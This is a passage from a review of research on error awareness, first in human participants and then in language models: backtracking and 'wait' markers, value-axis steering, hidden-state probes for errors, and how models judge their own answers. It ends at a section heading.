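In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) used a new task that produces many unreported errors. Participants saw four possible answers, such as a blue ball, a green ice cream, a red chair and a yellow bird, and then two more pictures. If one of these pictures matched an answer in both colour and kind, they had to choose that answer. Otherwise, they had to choose the answer whose colour and kind were both missing from the two pictures. They then judged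 whether their choice had been correct.

In the first study, 21 participants made errors on 18% of trials and detected 69% of those errors. They took 1,446 milliseconds on average to respond after a correct choice, 1,465 after a detected error and 1,485 after an undetected one. Responses after errors were significantly slower overall, but detecting the error made no significant difference (p = 0.42).

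Accuracy fell slightly after errors, from 74.4% to 71.3%. Niessen and colleagues think this may be because responses had a time limit, so people who slowed down were more likely to run out of time. Accuracy was 72.6% after detected errors and 68.8% after undetected ones, which might suggest awareness helps a little, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.09).

With only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of awareness. Niessen and colleagues estimate that a sample of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but the observed difference in accuracy was about 0.4.

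The slowing after undetected errors could mean that the brain registers these errors, but it could also come from whatever caused them. A participant whose attention is drifting might respond slowly for several trials and make an error during that time. Niessen and colleagues plotted response times around errors and found that people were slower just after an error than just before it, whether or not they had detected it. This is evidence against the drifting-attention explanation, but the plot included only 14% of the errors because the surrounding trials all had to be correct.

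Many undetected errors in this task were also mistakes rather than slips. In the second study, with 20 new participants, 76% of the errors on trials with a matching picture came from applying the other rule correctly. People detected only 36% of these errors. They had done what they intended, so there was no wrong movement for the brain to detect. There is no obvious reason for them to slow down afterwards, unless the trial left them unsure which rule to use.

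These studies give conflicting evidence on whether people need to notice an error to slow down after it. The antisaccade experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found slowing only after reported errors, but the large scanner study by Dali and colleagues found more slowing after unreported ones. Different tasks and ways of asking about errors probably explain some of the conflict. Niessen and colleagues note that asking for a judgement after every response draws attention to errors and may disrupt the adjustments researchers are trying to measure.

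### What does awareness add?

If people can correct errors and slow down afterwards without noticing the errors, the purpose of awareness is unclear. There is only weak evidence that awareness makes the next response more accurate. Kirschner and colleagues cite one earlier study in which accuracy improved only after errors that participants reported, and another in which awareness made no difference to accuracy.

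The typing data suggest that awareness may matter more for whether people attempt a repair at all. Across Pinet and Nozari's two studies, people pressed backspace after about 42% of the errors they reported, but only 12% of the errors they did not report. Awareness may lead people to make repairs, but stopping to delete a letter could also draw their attention to the error. A strong error signal in the brain could also make both awareness and repair more likely.

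Awareness may also help people make difficult repairs. In Pinet and Nozari's model, attention can take over when several letters are competing. Reported repairs succeed less often, which is consistent with this because, on their account, people are more likely to become aware of the harder ones. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare repairs of similar difficulty with and without awareness.

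### Which behaviour is evidence of awareness?

Neither a correction nor slowing down shows by itself that someone was aware of an error, even if the correction takes several steps and ends with the right answer. Both are useful evidence that a system may have registered an error, but researchers still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a correct response that arrived late or a difficult trial that slowed the next one.

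Pressing backspace is poor evidence that typists noticed a mistake, because they press it to fix the word whether or not they could say what went wrong. A report of the mistake is better evidence, especially if people make it with a separate error key.

Logan and Crump's experiment, in which a computer inserted errors into typed words, shows that people can sincerely report an error just from inspecting the result. A typist who sees a misspelled word can conclude that they made an error without having noticed anything while typing. Their reports are stronger evidence of noticing if they report an error when the word on the screen is correct and don't report one when the computer has inserted it, because the reports then depend on what they did and not just on how the result looks.

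Researchers can also ask people what the error was. Pinet and Nozari mention experiments in which participants had to identify which distracting item they had responded to. If typists could regularly name the wrong letter they had typed after the computer had secretly corrected it, they could not be reading the answer off the screen. If they also bet confidently on their answer, it would be harder to dismiss as a guess.

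## What happens inside a reasoning model when it backtracks?

Much of the debate about backtracking in language models goes back to a short passage that the Chinese company DeepSeek printed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model that was still in training had to find the solutions of this equation, where a is greater than 1:

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squared both sides twice to remove the square roots, which left

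x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Some lines later, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and started squaring both sides again.

The steps that DeepSeek printed before the first "Wait" are correct, and the model repeated them afterwards, even though the passage reads as if the model had just noticed a mistake. There may have been a mistake in the lines that DeepSeek left out.

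DeepSeek found the passage striking because nobody had given the model examples of how to reconsider. The company had trained it only by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and the successful kinds of attempt become more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and a simple format, not on the content of the reasoning. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this the model's "aha moment" and presented it as a way of reasoning the model had developed by itself.

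Longer responses may explain part of the increase, since they leave more room for every word. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and responses became much longer. But length alone is unlikely to have made a nearly absent word common.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning causes models to write "wait" by counting the word in the output of open models at different stages of training. They looked at 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training to reason or converse. All of these base models wrote "wait" very rarely or never.

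Reinforcement learning raised the share of competition mathematics problems that the models solved by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Yet in 17 of the 18 cases, the trained model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One of the largest models went from solving 10.8% of the problems to 91.4%, and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its first score was so low partly because the test's instructions did not suit the untrained model.)

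The exception was a small model that wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens before training and about once every 3,450 tokens afterwards, mostly to begin a correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model had already learned the word from examples of reasoning, but the developers' description of the training data doesn't show whether this is true.

Models picked up the word much more reliably from training data. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models fine-tuned on examples of long written reasoning, all from base models that lacked the word, and 13 came to write it regularly. In the OLMo-3 family, whose developers publish models from every stage of training, the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a late stage of pretraining that included chains of thought.

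Kou and colleagues also trained a small model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait." The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear at all in a sample of three million tokens, while the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they allowed longer responses, so the length limit was not the reason.

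Reinforcement learning sometimes increases the use of "wait" instead of removing it. The OLMo-3 developers' own reinforcement learning raised the word's rate from about 5 to about 12 per thousand tokens. The model also used the word differently. Before this training, it wrote things like "Wait, is that correct?" Afterwards, one solution contained the word 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

These results show that models can become much better at mathematics without the word "wait", so its frequency is a poor measure of how well a model reasons. They do not show where DeepSeek's "wait" came from, because the largest model in the 18 cases had 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while DeepSeek's had 671 billion. Models that reason without writing text also reverse their provisional answers, according to *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*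 (2026), so backtracking does not require the word.

Where a word came from doesn't tell us what prompts its use. People learn to say "ouch" from others, but they still say it mostly when something hurts. To find out whether a reasoning model's use of "wait" is similar, researchers have to look at the model's hidden states.

### A signal that falls before a backtrack

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal of whether a model's current approach is likely to succeed. In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a position is the reward a system can expect from there on. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters.

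They needed text in which the prospects of success change at a known point, so they had another model write 300 conversations based on a guessing game. The player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule. Given the paragraph "I just ate a sandwich", the player might then write:

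I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it.

The attempt satisfies the rule only once the dash appears. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on such paragraphs, averaged its hidden states over the words after the dash, and subtracted the average over the words before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences across all the conversations.

To apply the axis to other text, they measured the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the axis, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. On 25 rules that they had not used to build the axis, this similarity separated the words before success from those after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

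The game did not involve backtracking, so the axis need not have been related to it. Jiang and colleagues had the model solve 455 questions from a school mathematics competition, ten times each. About a third of the solutions contained at least one of 13 phrases they counted as backtracking, such as "Wait", "Actually" or "I made a mistake". The average reading on the axis was lower in these solutions than in the others, even at the same distance into the text, and it dropped sharply just before the phrase.

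A signal can fall before a backtrack without contributing to it, so the researchers also steered the model. More of its solutions contained backtracking phrases when they pushed its hidden states down the axis, and fewer did when they pushed them up. Steering up also made the model answer "yes" more often when they asked whether an unfinished solution would turn out to be correct. It answered "yes" less often when they asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, so steering was not simply making the word "yes" more likely.

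Longer solutions may account for some of the effect on backtracking. In programming tasks, steering down made the model write longer solutions with rambling comments, and a longer solution is more likely to contain at least one of the phrases. Length would not explain why the reading drops just before a backtrack when nobody is steering the model.

A second group found a similar axis by a different method. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to move through a maze with rewarded and punished routes. The researchers extracted a direction for each kind of route from the models' hidden states. Jiang and colleagues note that steering along this axis also affected backtracking and stated confidence in unrelated tasks. This makes it less likely that the value axis is a quirk of the guessing game.

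### A direction that the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark where the reasoning model backtracked. They then took the reasoning model's hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the overall average. They repeated this with the hidden states of the original base model as it processed the same text.

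The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model's hidden states made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model's direction seems to represent something more abstract than the word "wait", which led to backtracking only after the fine-tuning. It did not work by directly making "wait" more probable as the next word.

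Ward and colleagues do not identify what that is. The base model may have learned, from predicting human writing, to represent the kind of passage after which a writer reconsiders. Fine-tuning could then have connected this representation to the model's own writing. If so, some of the reasoning model's internal mechanism for backtracking came from the base model, as did the word.

The direction cannot be the whole mechanism, because it was present in much of the model's ordinary reasoning and some backtracks occurred without it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several influences. They also found that adding random noise to the hidden states made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, so a general disturbance may be enough to trigger the word.

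"Wait" may not always mark the same process either. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified features in the same reasoning model's hidden states that made the word more or less likely. Different features led to different behaviour, including starting again, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. Only some of these involve treating an earlier step as wrong.

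### When the expected answer changes

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe to predict, from the hidden states so far, which of the four options the model would give as its final answer. Unlike some other researchers' probes, it does not predict whether that answer will be wrong. If the probe's prediction changes partway through the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues call this a shift in the model's belief.

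In one example, the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe became 90% confident of an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed. In another example, about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change.

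Boppana and colleagues separated responses like the second example from the rest. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses, the probe started at 90% confidence or higher and never fell below it. They then had another language model label three kinds of turning point in the text:

| Share of reasoning steps | Probe always at least 90% confident | Other responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Backtracks | 0.1% | 0.3% |
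| Reconsiderations | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Sudden realisations | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| All turning points | 2.0% | 4.5% |

Boppana and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Turning points were about twice as common per step in the less confident responses, and backtracks perhaps three times as common, but both still occurred when the probe was confident throughout. A response could also miss the 90% mark without any large shift in belief.

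If shifts in the probe's confidence cause backtracks, or backtracks cause the shifts, the two should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within ten steps of a sudden shift. DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift on one set of questions, but not on a harder set. In GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended heavily on the window size, so the study does not establish a consistent order.

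This does not necessarily conflict with the sharp drop in the value axis. A model can become less confident in its method without favouring a different answer, and the two studies used different models. The labels also add uncertainty. Kou and colleagues tested language models as judges against human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. Revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences during reinforcement learning according to the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one model's. A second model's labels came close to the experts'. Boppana and colleagues used a different judge, which may have done better, but small differences between rare events still deserve some caution.

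### How good an alarm is "wait"?

Kou and colleagues tested whether models write "wait" more after real errors, which none of the studies above shows. For each mathematics problem, they took the first few steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appeared within the next two sentences.

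A backtracking marker after the planted error counts as a hit, and one after the correct version counts as a false alarm. The hit and false alarm rates are used to calculate d', which measures how well the markers separate errors from correct steps, and the criterion, which measures the model's bias against writing markers.

Kou and colleagues applied the test to three OLMo-3 models before and after reinforcement learning. The Think models had already been fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, while the RL-Zero model started reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The percentages below are calculated from the d' and criterion that Kou and colleagues report.

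| Model | d' | Criterion | Marker after an error | Marker after correct steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think, 7 billion parameters, before | 0.82 | −0.14 | 71% | 39% |
| Think, 7 billion, after | 1.02 | −0.19 | 76% | 37% |
| Think, 32 billion, before | 0.97 | −0.20 | 75% | 39% |
| Think, 32 billion, after | 0.86 | −0.05 | 68% | 35% |
| RL-Zero, 7 billion, before | 0.57 | 0.11 | 57% | 35% |
| RL-Zero, 7 billion, after | 1.09 | −0.24 | 78% | 38% |

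In the smaller Think model, d' rose from 0.82 to 1.02, which means that a marker followed about 5 more of every 100 errors and 2 fewer of every 100 correct passages. Kou and colleagues describe this alarm as almost unchanged, which seems right, especially since d' fell slightly in the larger Think model. Reinforcement learning made a clear difference only in the RL-Zero model, where the share of errors followed by a marker rose by about 21 percentage points and the share of correct passages followed by one rose by 3.

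A d' of about 1 means that markers are more likely after errors, but a marker is still weak evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose that one passage in twenty contains an error. In 1,000 passages, the smaller Think model would write a marker after 38 of the 50 with errors and 355 of the 950 without. Only about one marker in ten would follow an error, so a reader of the chain of thought would be wrong to treat each "wait" as a sign that the model had found a mistake.

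A marker such as "wait" can be useful even when nothing is wrong, since checking a correct step only adds some text. But it can also change what the model writes next. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps that the RL-Zero model had not been about to revise. At the end of its training, the model revised about 21% of these steps after "Wait," compared with 5.5% after "Next,". A language model judged which continuations were revisions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests that "wait" can prompt a reconsideration as well as result from one.

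The planted errors may also be easier to catch than the model's own. When a model makes a mistake, the cause may still be present when it rechecks the step, as in Fleming and Daw's case where both signals share the same noise. Nothing inside the model caused the planted errors. The test is closer to the typing experiment in which the computer inserted wrong letters and typists accepted the blame. A good score shows that the model can find an error in the text in front of it, but not that it can monitor how it produced that text.

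### Doubt about the approach, or detection of an error?

A drop along the value axis could mean that the model has detected a particular error. It could also mean only that the current attempt is going badly, which can happen even when every step so far is correct. For example, a person may restart a long calculation halfway through because the numbers are becoming unwieldy.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment with computer code points towards the second explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B correct solutions to 225 programming problems, along with versions they had damaged in various ways. The average reading was lower for the damaged versions. The difference was largest when they had shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and next largest when they had replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69). It was smaller for real bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables makes code harder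 to follow but not wrong, so a signal for errors should have responded more to the bugs than to the renaming.

Training can also change the reading for reasons unrelated to correctness. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model to pick a favourite word from a list. The reading was highest on that word in 21% of tests before this training and in 36% afterwards. Naming parts of a program after a favourite word such as "keyboard" does not make the program more likely to work, but when the researchers asked some of these models to do so, the models wrote fewer comments, much as they did when steered up the axis.

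A model can therefore learn to write "wait" from its training data and still write it partly in response to its own internal state. The evidence so far suggests that this state is closer to low confidence in the current approach than to detection of a specific mistake. Even a first-order system, in Fleming and Daw's terms, could have this kind of low confidence.

The planted errors are the main evidence that the markers depend on something more specific than general difficulty. The two versions of each solution differed by a single arithmetic error, so general difficulty cannot explain why the markers were more common after the version with the error. But an error could have this effect just by lowering the model's confidence, without any part of the model representing which step was wrong. The markers appeared in OLMo-3 and the value axis in Qwen3-8B, so these results do not show whether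 a planted error lowers the reading on that axis.

Researchers could combine the two experiments by planting errors in one model's solutions, steering it up the value axis and measuring how often its markers follow errors and correct steps. If the markers became rarer after both while d' stayed the same, the axis would be controlling how readily the model reconsiders. If d' also fell, steering would be interfering with the model's information about the errors. Researchers could also check whether the model returns to the step with the error or starts again from the beginning.

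### The leading models of late 2026

All this hidden-state evidence comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of it comes from models with about eight billion parameters, and even the largest, DeepSeek-R1, dates from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on them. Two of the three researchers behind the value axis work at Anthropic, but their paper reports results only for open models. Kou and colleagues say that reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models remains untested.

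For the closed models, some evidence comes from behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model when the card was published in April, includes cases where the model repeatedly tries and fails to write the right answer, as described in *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the card. In one case, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" when its reasoning supported 405 or 810, and wrote, "I keep writing the wrong number!" According to the notes, the model usually recovers eventually. In such cases, the model appears to be right that its answer is wrong, but it cannot immediately correct it. The text alone does not show whether an internal error signal led the model to say the answer was wrong, or whether it inferred the mistake from rereading what it had just written.

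## Do models register errors that they do not report?

A model that writes "I keep writing the wrong number!" is reporting its errors, but models more often reach wrong answers with no sign of doubt in the text. Yuan and colleagues argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models' hidden states still differ between wrong and right reasoning.

In one study, language models solved mathematics problems step by step, and researchers trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was about 0.95. The model rated its own confidence almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as for right ones (4.87). For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model rated its confidence at 4 or higher while the probe classed the solution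 as wrong.

The figure of 0.95 is not typical. On held-out problems, the AUROC was 0.72 for a smaller Qwen model, 0.74 for a 7-billion-parameter one, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a small reasoning model DeepSeek made from Qwen. The highest figure, 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, comes only from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. For the smallest model, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 on the held-out problems.

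The largest model also solved only 33% of the problems, while the seven-billion version solved 62%. This is odd, and some of the largest model's answers may have been marked wrong for reasons other than faulty reasoning, such as reaching a length limit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier test. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that could be scored were correct. A probe can easily learn to recognise an unfinished solution.

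Yuan and colleagues also argue that the signal can't be detected from the text. After the first step of a solution, their probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step had 0.59. But this classifier relied on word frequencies, so it could have missed a great deal in the text. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict correctness by reading the same opening tokens as a probe, and it did about as well as the probe. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found only a small advantage for hidden states in two Qwen3 reasoning models. Their probe reached 0.81 on complete solutions, while eleven simple features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, gave 0.77 or 0.78.

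The confidence ratings also carried some information about errors, with an AUROC of 0.67 despite the small difference between 4.55 and 4.87. The model therefore did report its errors, but poorly.

### Four attempts to use the signal

If hidden states contain a sign that the reasoning is wrong, a model might use it to perform better. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

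They first tried steering the models by removing the probe's "error" direction from the hidden states during reasoning. This raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

Next they sampled up to 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, the larger model's accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% for picking a solution at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. Yet at least one of the 12 was right for 91% of the problems. For the smaller model, choosing by error score was slightly more accurate than picking at random (62% compared with 56%).

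In the same study, asking the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, while asking them to revise only the incorrect ones raised it by 1 point.

Finally, they used activation patching on problems that the models solved only some of the time. They copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and to zero when they mixed the old and new states in equal parts.

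The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal errors but not correct them. But in their patching experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which fits that conclusion poorly. These percentages match a test of 15 problems, so the model may have solved seven problems instead of five. A test that small is only weak evidence for or against a benefit from subtraction.

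If the probe could tell a wrong solution from a right one to the same problem, choosing the solution with the lowest of 12 error scores should have worked much better than choosing at random. It did not, so the probe may mostly have learned which *problems* the model gets wrong.

### Forecasting failure and detecting an error

A signal counts as error detection only if it responds to the error itself, because a probe that has only learned to recognise hard problems can predict failure before the model has made an error.

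Probes trained on a model's hidden states can predict quite well, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) reported an AUROC as high as 0.85 for such probes on mathematics problems. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on trivia questions in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. These probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

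Forecasts seem to get harder when the model reasons for longer. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC of Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was present in a form that a simple probe could not extract.

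Yuan and colleagues report a first-step AUROC of 0.79, which is in the same range. They take it to mean that the model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, and they stress that the signal is present before any error appears in the text. If no error has occurred yet, the signal cannot be a response to one.

To check whether problem difficulty explained their results, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared error scores between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In three of the four ordinary models they list, wrong solutions scored higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the fourth, the difference was 0.13. In the reasoning model, wrong solutions scored lower by 0.30 standard deviations, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.45).

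The researchers suggest that the reasoning model had too few problems with both right and wrong solutions to show a difference. It had 14, but one of the ordinary models showed a difference of 0.63 with only 13. The study therefore provides no evidence that the probe detected anything beyond problem difficulty in its one reasoning model, which is the model most relevant to backtracking.

Kirin tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. Given a right and a wrong solution to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty cannot explain this, since both solutions are to the same puzzle. But the probe could still be predicting a later error rather than detecting one already made, because one attempt may start with a worse plan.

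In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made a comparison that comes closer to showing detection. They trained probes at different points in the text to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In one small model, the AUROC rose from 0.76 at the end of a trivia question to 0.85 at the words that gave the answer. For mathematics questions it rose from 0.72 to 0.92. The probe at the end of the question could only forecast an error, because the model had not yet answered, so the increase seems to reflect something about the answer it gave. This is not a general error signal, since probes trained on one kind of task rarely did better on another than the model's output probabilities did.

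If a model detects an error in its reasoning, its hidden states should change around the step that went wrong. To look for this change, Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points in wrong solutions and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some solutions, the chance of success fell sharply partway through, as it might after a sign error.

The correctness probe was particularly poor at catching wrong solutions that had become unrecoverable after a fatal step. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong when they ended, compared with about 47% of wrong solutions that had stayed recoverable throughout. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. In the four-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find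 that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

The larger model showed a faint sign of detection. The probe's estimate that the answer would be right was lower at the fatal step than at other steps of similar depth. The smaller model showed no such dip. A better test might find more evidence of detection, because this one identified each fatal step from only 4 to 16 restarts per point and used some hidden states from slightly too early in the text.

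Planted errors give a much clearer result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-turn arithmetic problems and replaced one of each model's earlier answers with a wrong one. In all five, a probe distinguished these conversations from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error the probe had not been trained on. The non-reasoning models never expressed doubt in their text, and the one reasoning model did so only 1–2% of the time.

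Goel and colleagues' probe detected planted errors but could not predict which ones would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This second result is less certain, because the models solved only 23–31% of these problems in the first place, so few answers could change from right to wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes showed the opposite pattern, predicting failure when no error was present.

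The models' response to the planted errors is a good example of implicit error detection. But these errors, like the ones in Kou and colleagues' test, may be easier to register than errors the models make themselves.

### Stated confidence at the first wrong step

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied errors that models made themselves. Four open models solved mathematics problems and, after each step, gave a percentage for how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions, without showing it the confidence figures. In a blind check of 30 solutions, its choice of step matched Theron's 28 times.

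The models' average stated confidence at the first error was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at about 9% of errors in Llama and at fewer than 2% in the other models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's confidence figures with 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. As a check, Theron did the same after correct steps.

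| Model | Stated confidence at first error | Right answer after an error, 95% inserted | Right answer after an error, 10% inserted | Right answer after a correct step, 95% inserted | Right answer after a correct step, 10% inserted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
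| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low figure raised the rate of correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points, even though it did not identify the error. But after correct steps, it lowered the share of right answers by 3.5 to 18.1 points. When the models were also instructed to re-examine their work if confidence was below 50%, Llama's drop grew to 22.8 points.

With those instructions, the low figure made the models reconsider almost as often after correct steps as after wrong ones. Words such as "wait" or "recalculate" appeared in 92.3% of Llama's continuations after errors and 91.7% after correct steps. For Phi-4, the rate was 83.5% in both cases. The inserted doubt therefore worked like a change of criterion, making the models more likely to reconsider almost regardless of whether there was an error.

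With the extra instructions, Llama gained 15.9 right answers for every 100 wrong steps that Theron marked as doubtful, but lost 22.8 for every 100 correct steps marked the same way. The gains would therefore outweigh the losses only if more than 59% of the marked steps were real errors (22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8)).

Theron concludes that self-correction fails because models do not detect their errors, not because they cannot repair them. This seems to overstate the models' ability to repair errors. Even when Theron inserted a sentence identifying a step as probably wrong, the models reached the right answer only 13–43% of the time.

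The first half also goes further than the data. Stated confidence was between 95% and 100% in solutions with no errors too, so it barely differed between correct and incorrect solutions. We therefore cannot tell from these answers what the models had registered, just as we could not with the typist who never reported an error. Theron did not examine hidden states. The possible explanations Theron lists include the reporting format, a tendency to stand by what the model has just written, and an inability to check it. None of the four models was a reasoning model.

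### Judging an answer after giving it

A model may report more errors when asked separately about an answer it has already given. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without any reasoning. They then showed the model each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no.

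Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. It could tell them apart fairly well (d' = 1.67) but was strongly biased towards accepting answers (criterion = 1.34). On a subset of the questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers that the researchers attributed to "the candidate". This difference need not mean that it favours its own answers because they are its own, since a model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds most convincing.

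The researchers tested whether Gemma's verdicts came from the same signal that had produced its answers. If they did, the probabilities it had given to the words of an answer should predict whether it later rejected that answer. Among wrong answers, these probabilities predicted rejection no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the confidence Gemma had stated when answering was a better predictor (AUROC 0.74). This fits a second-order model, in which a partly separate signal evaluates the choice.

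They looked for that signal at the line break immediately after the answer. These models attend only to earlier text, so the hidden state there cannot depend on the later request to check the answer. A probe at the line break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.96, which wrong answers Gemma would reject, so the hidden state already contained much of the verdict before the request. The best combination of outward measures, including stated confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.72.

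The hidden state also contained a little information about whether Gemma could repair an error. When Gemma later replaced a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. The line-break probe predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.61, while the outward measures were no better than chance.

To test whether the verdict depends on this state, the researchers replaced the words of the answer with uninformative averages. This lowered d' from 1.17 to 0.09 on the questions used for the test. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the line break's state at layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. A probe could also read the coming verdict from the states at some later positions, but restoring those had no effect, so a probe can read information that the model may not be using.

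Removing the information at the line break alone made no difference to the model's verdict. Removing it at the last word of the answer in the earlier layers badly disrupted the verdict. In some middle layers, removing it at both positions did more damage than removing it at the last word alone (a d' of 0.31 instead of 0.82), so the two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the information used for the verdict.

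It is less certain that they hold an evaluation. The restored state could instead carry the answer itself, which later layers would then evaluate. The researchers have reasonable but indirect grounds for favouring an evaluation. The line break matters most in the layers where the probe decodes the verdict best, while the last word of the answer matters in earlier layers.

The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, except that hiding the answer from the model lowered its d' only from 1.44 to 0.83. The researchers suggest that the model could still judge how difficult the question was. If so, more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors, as measured by d', came from predicting them from the question's difficulty.

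### What was each intervention meant to change?

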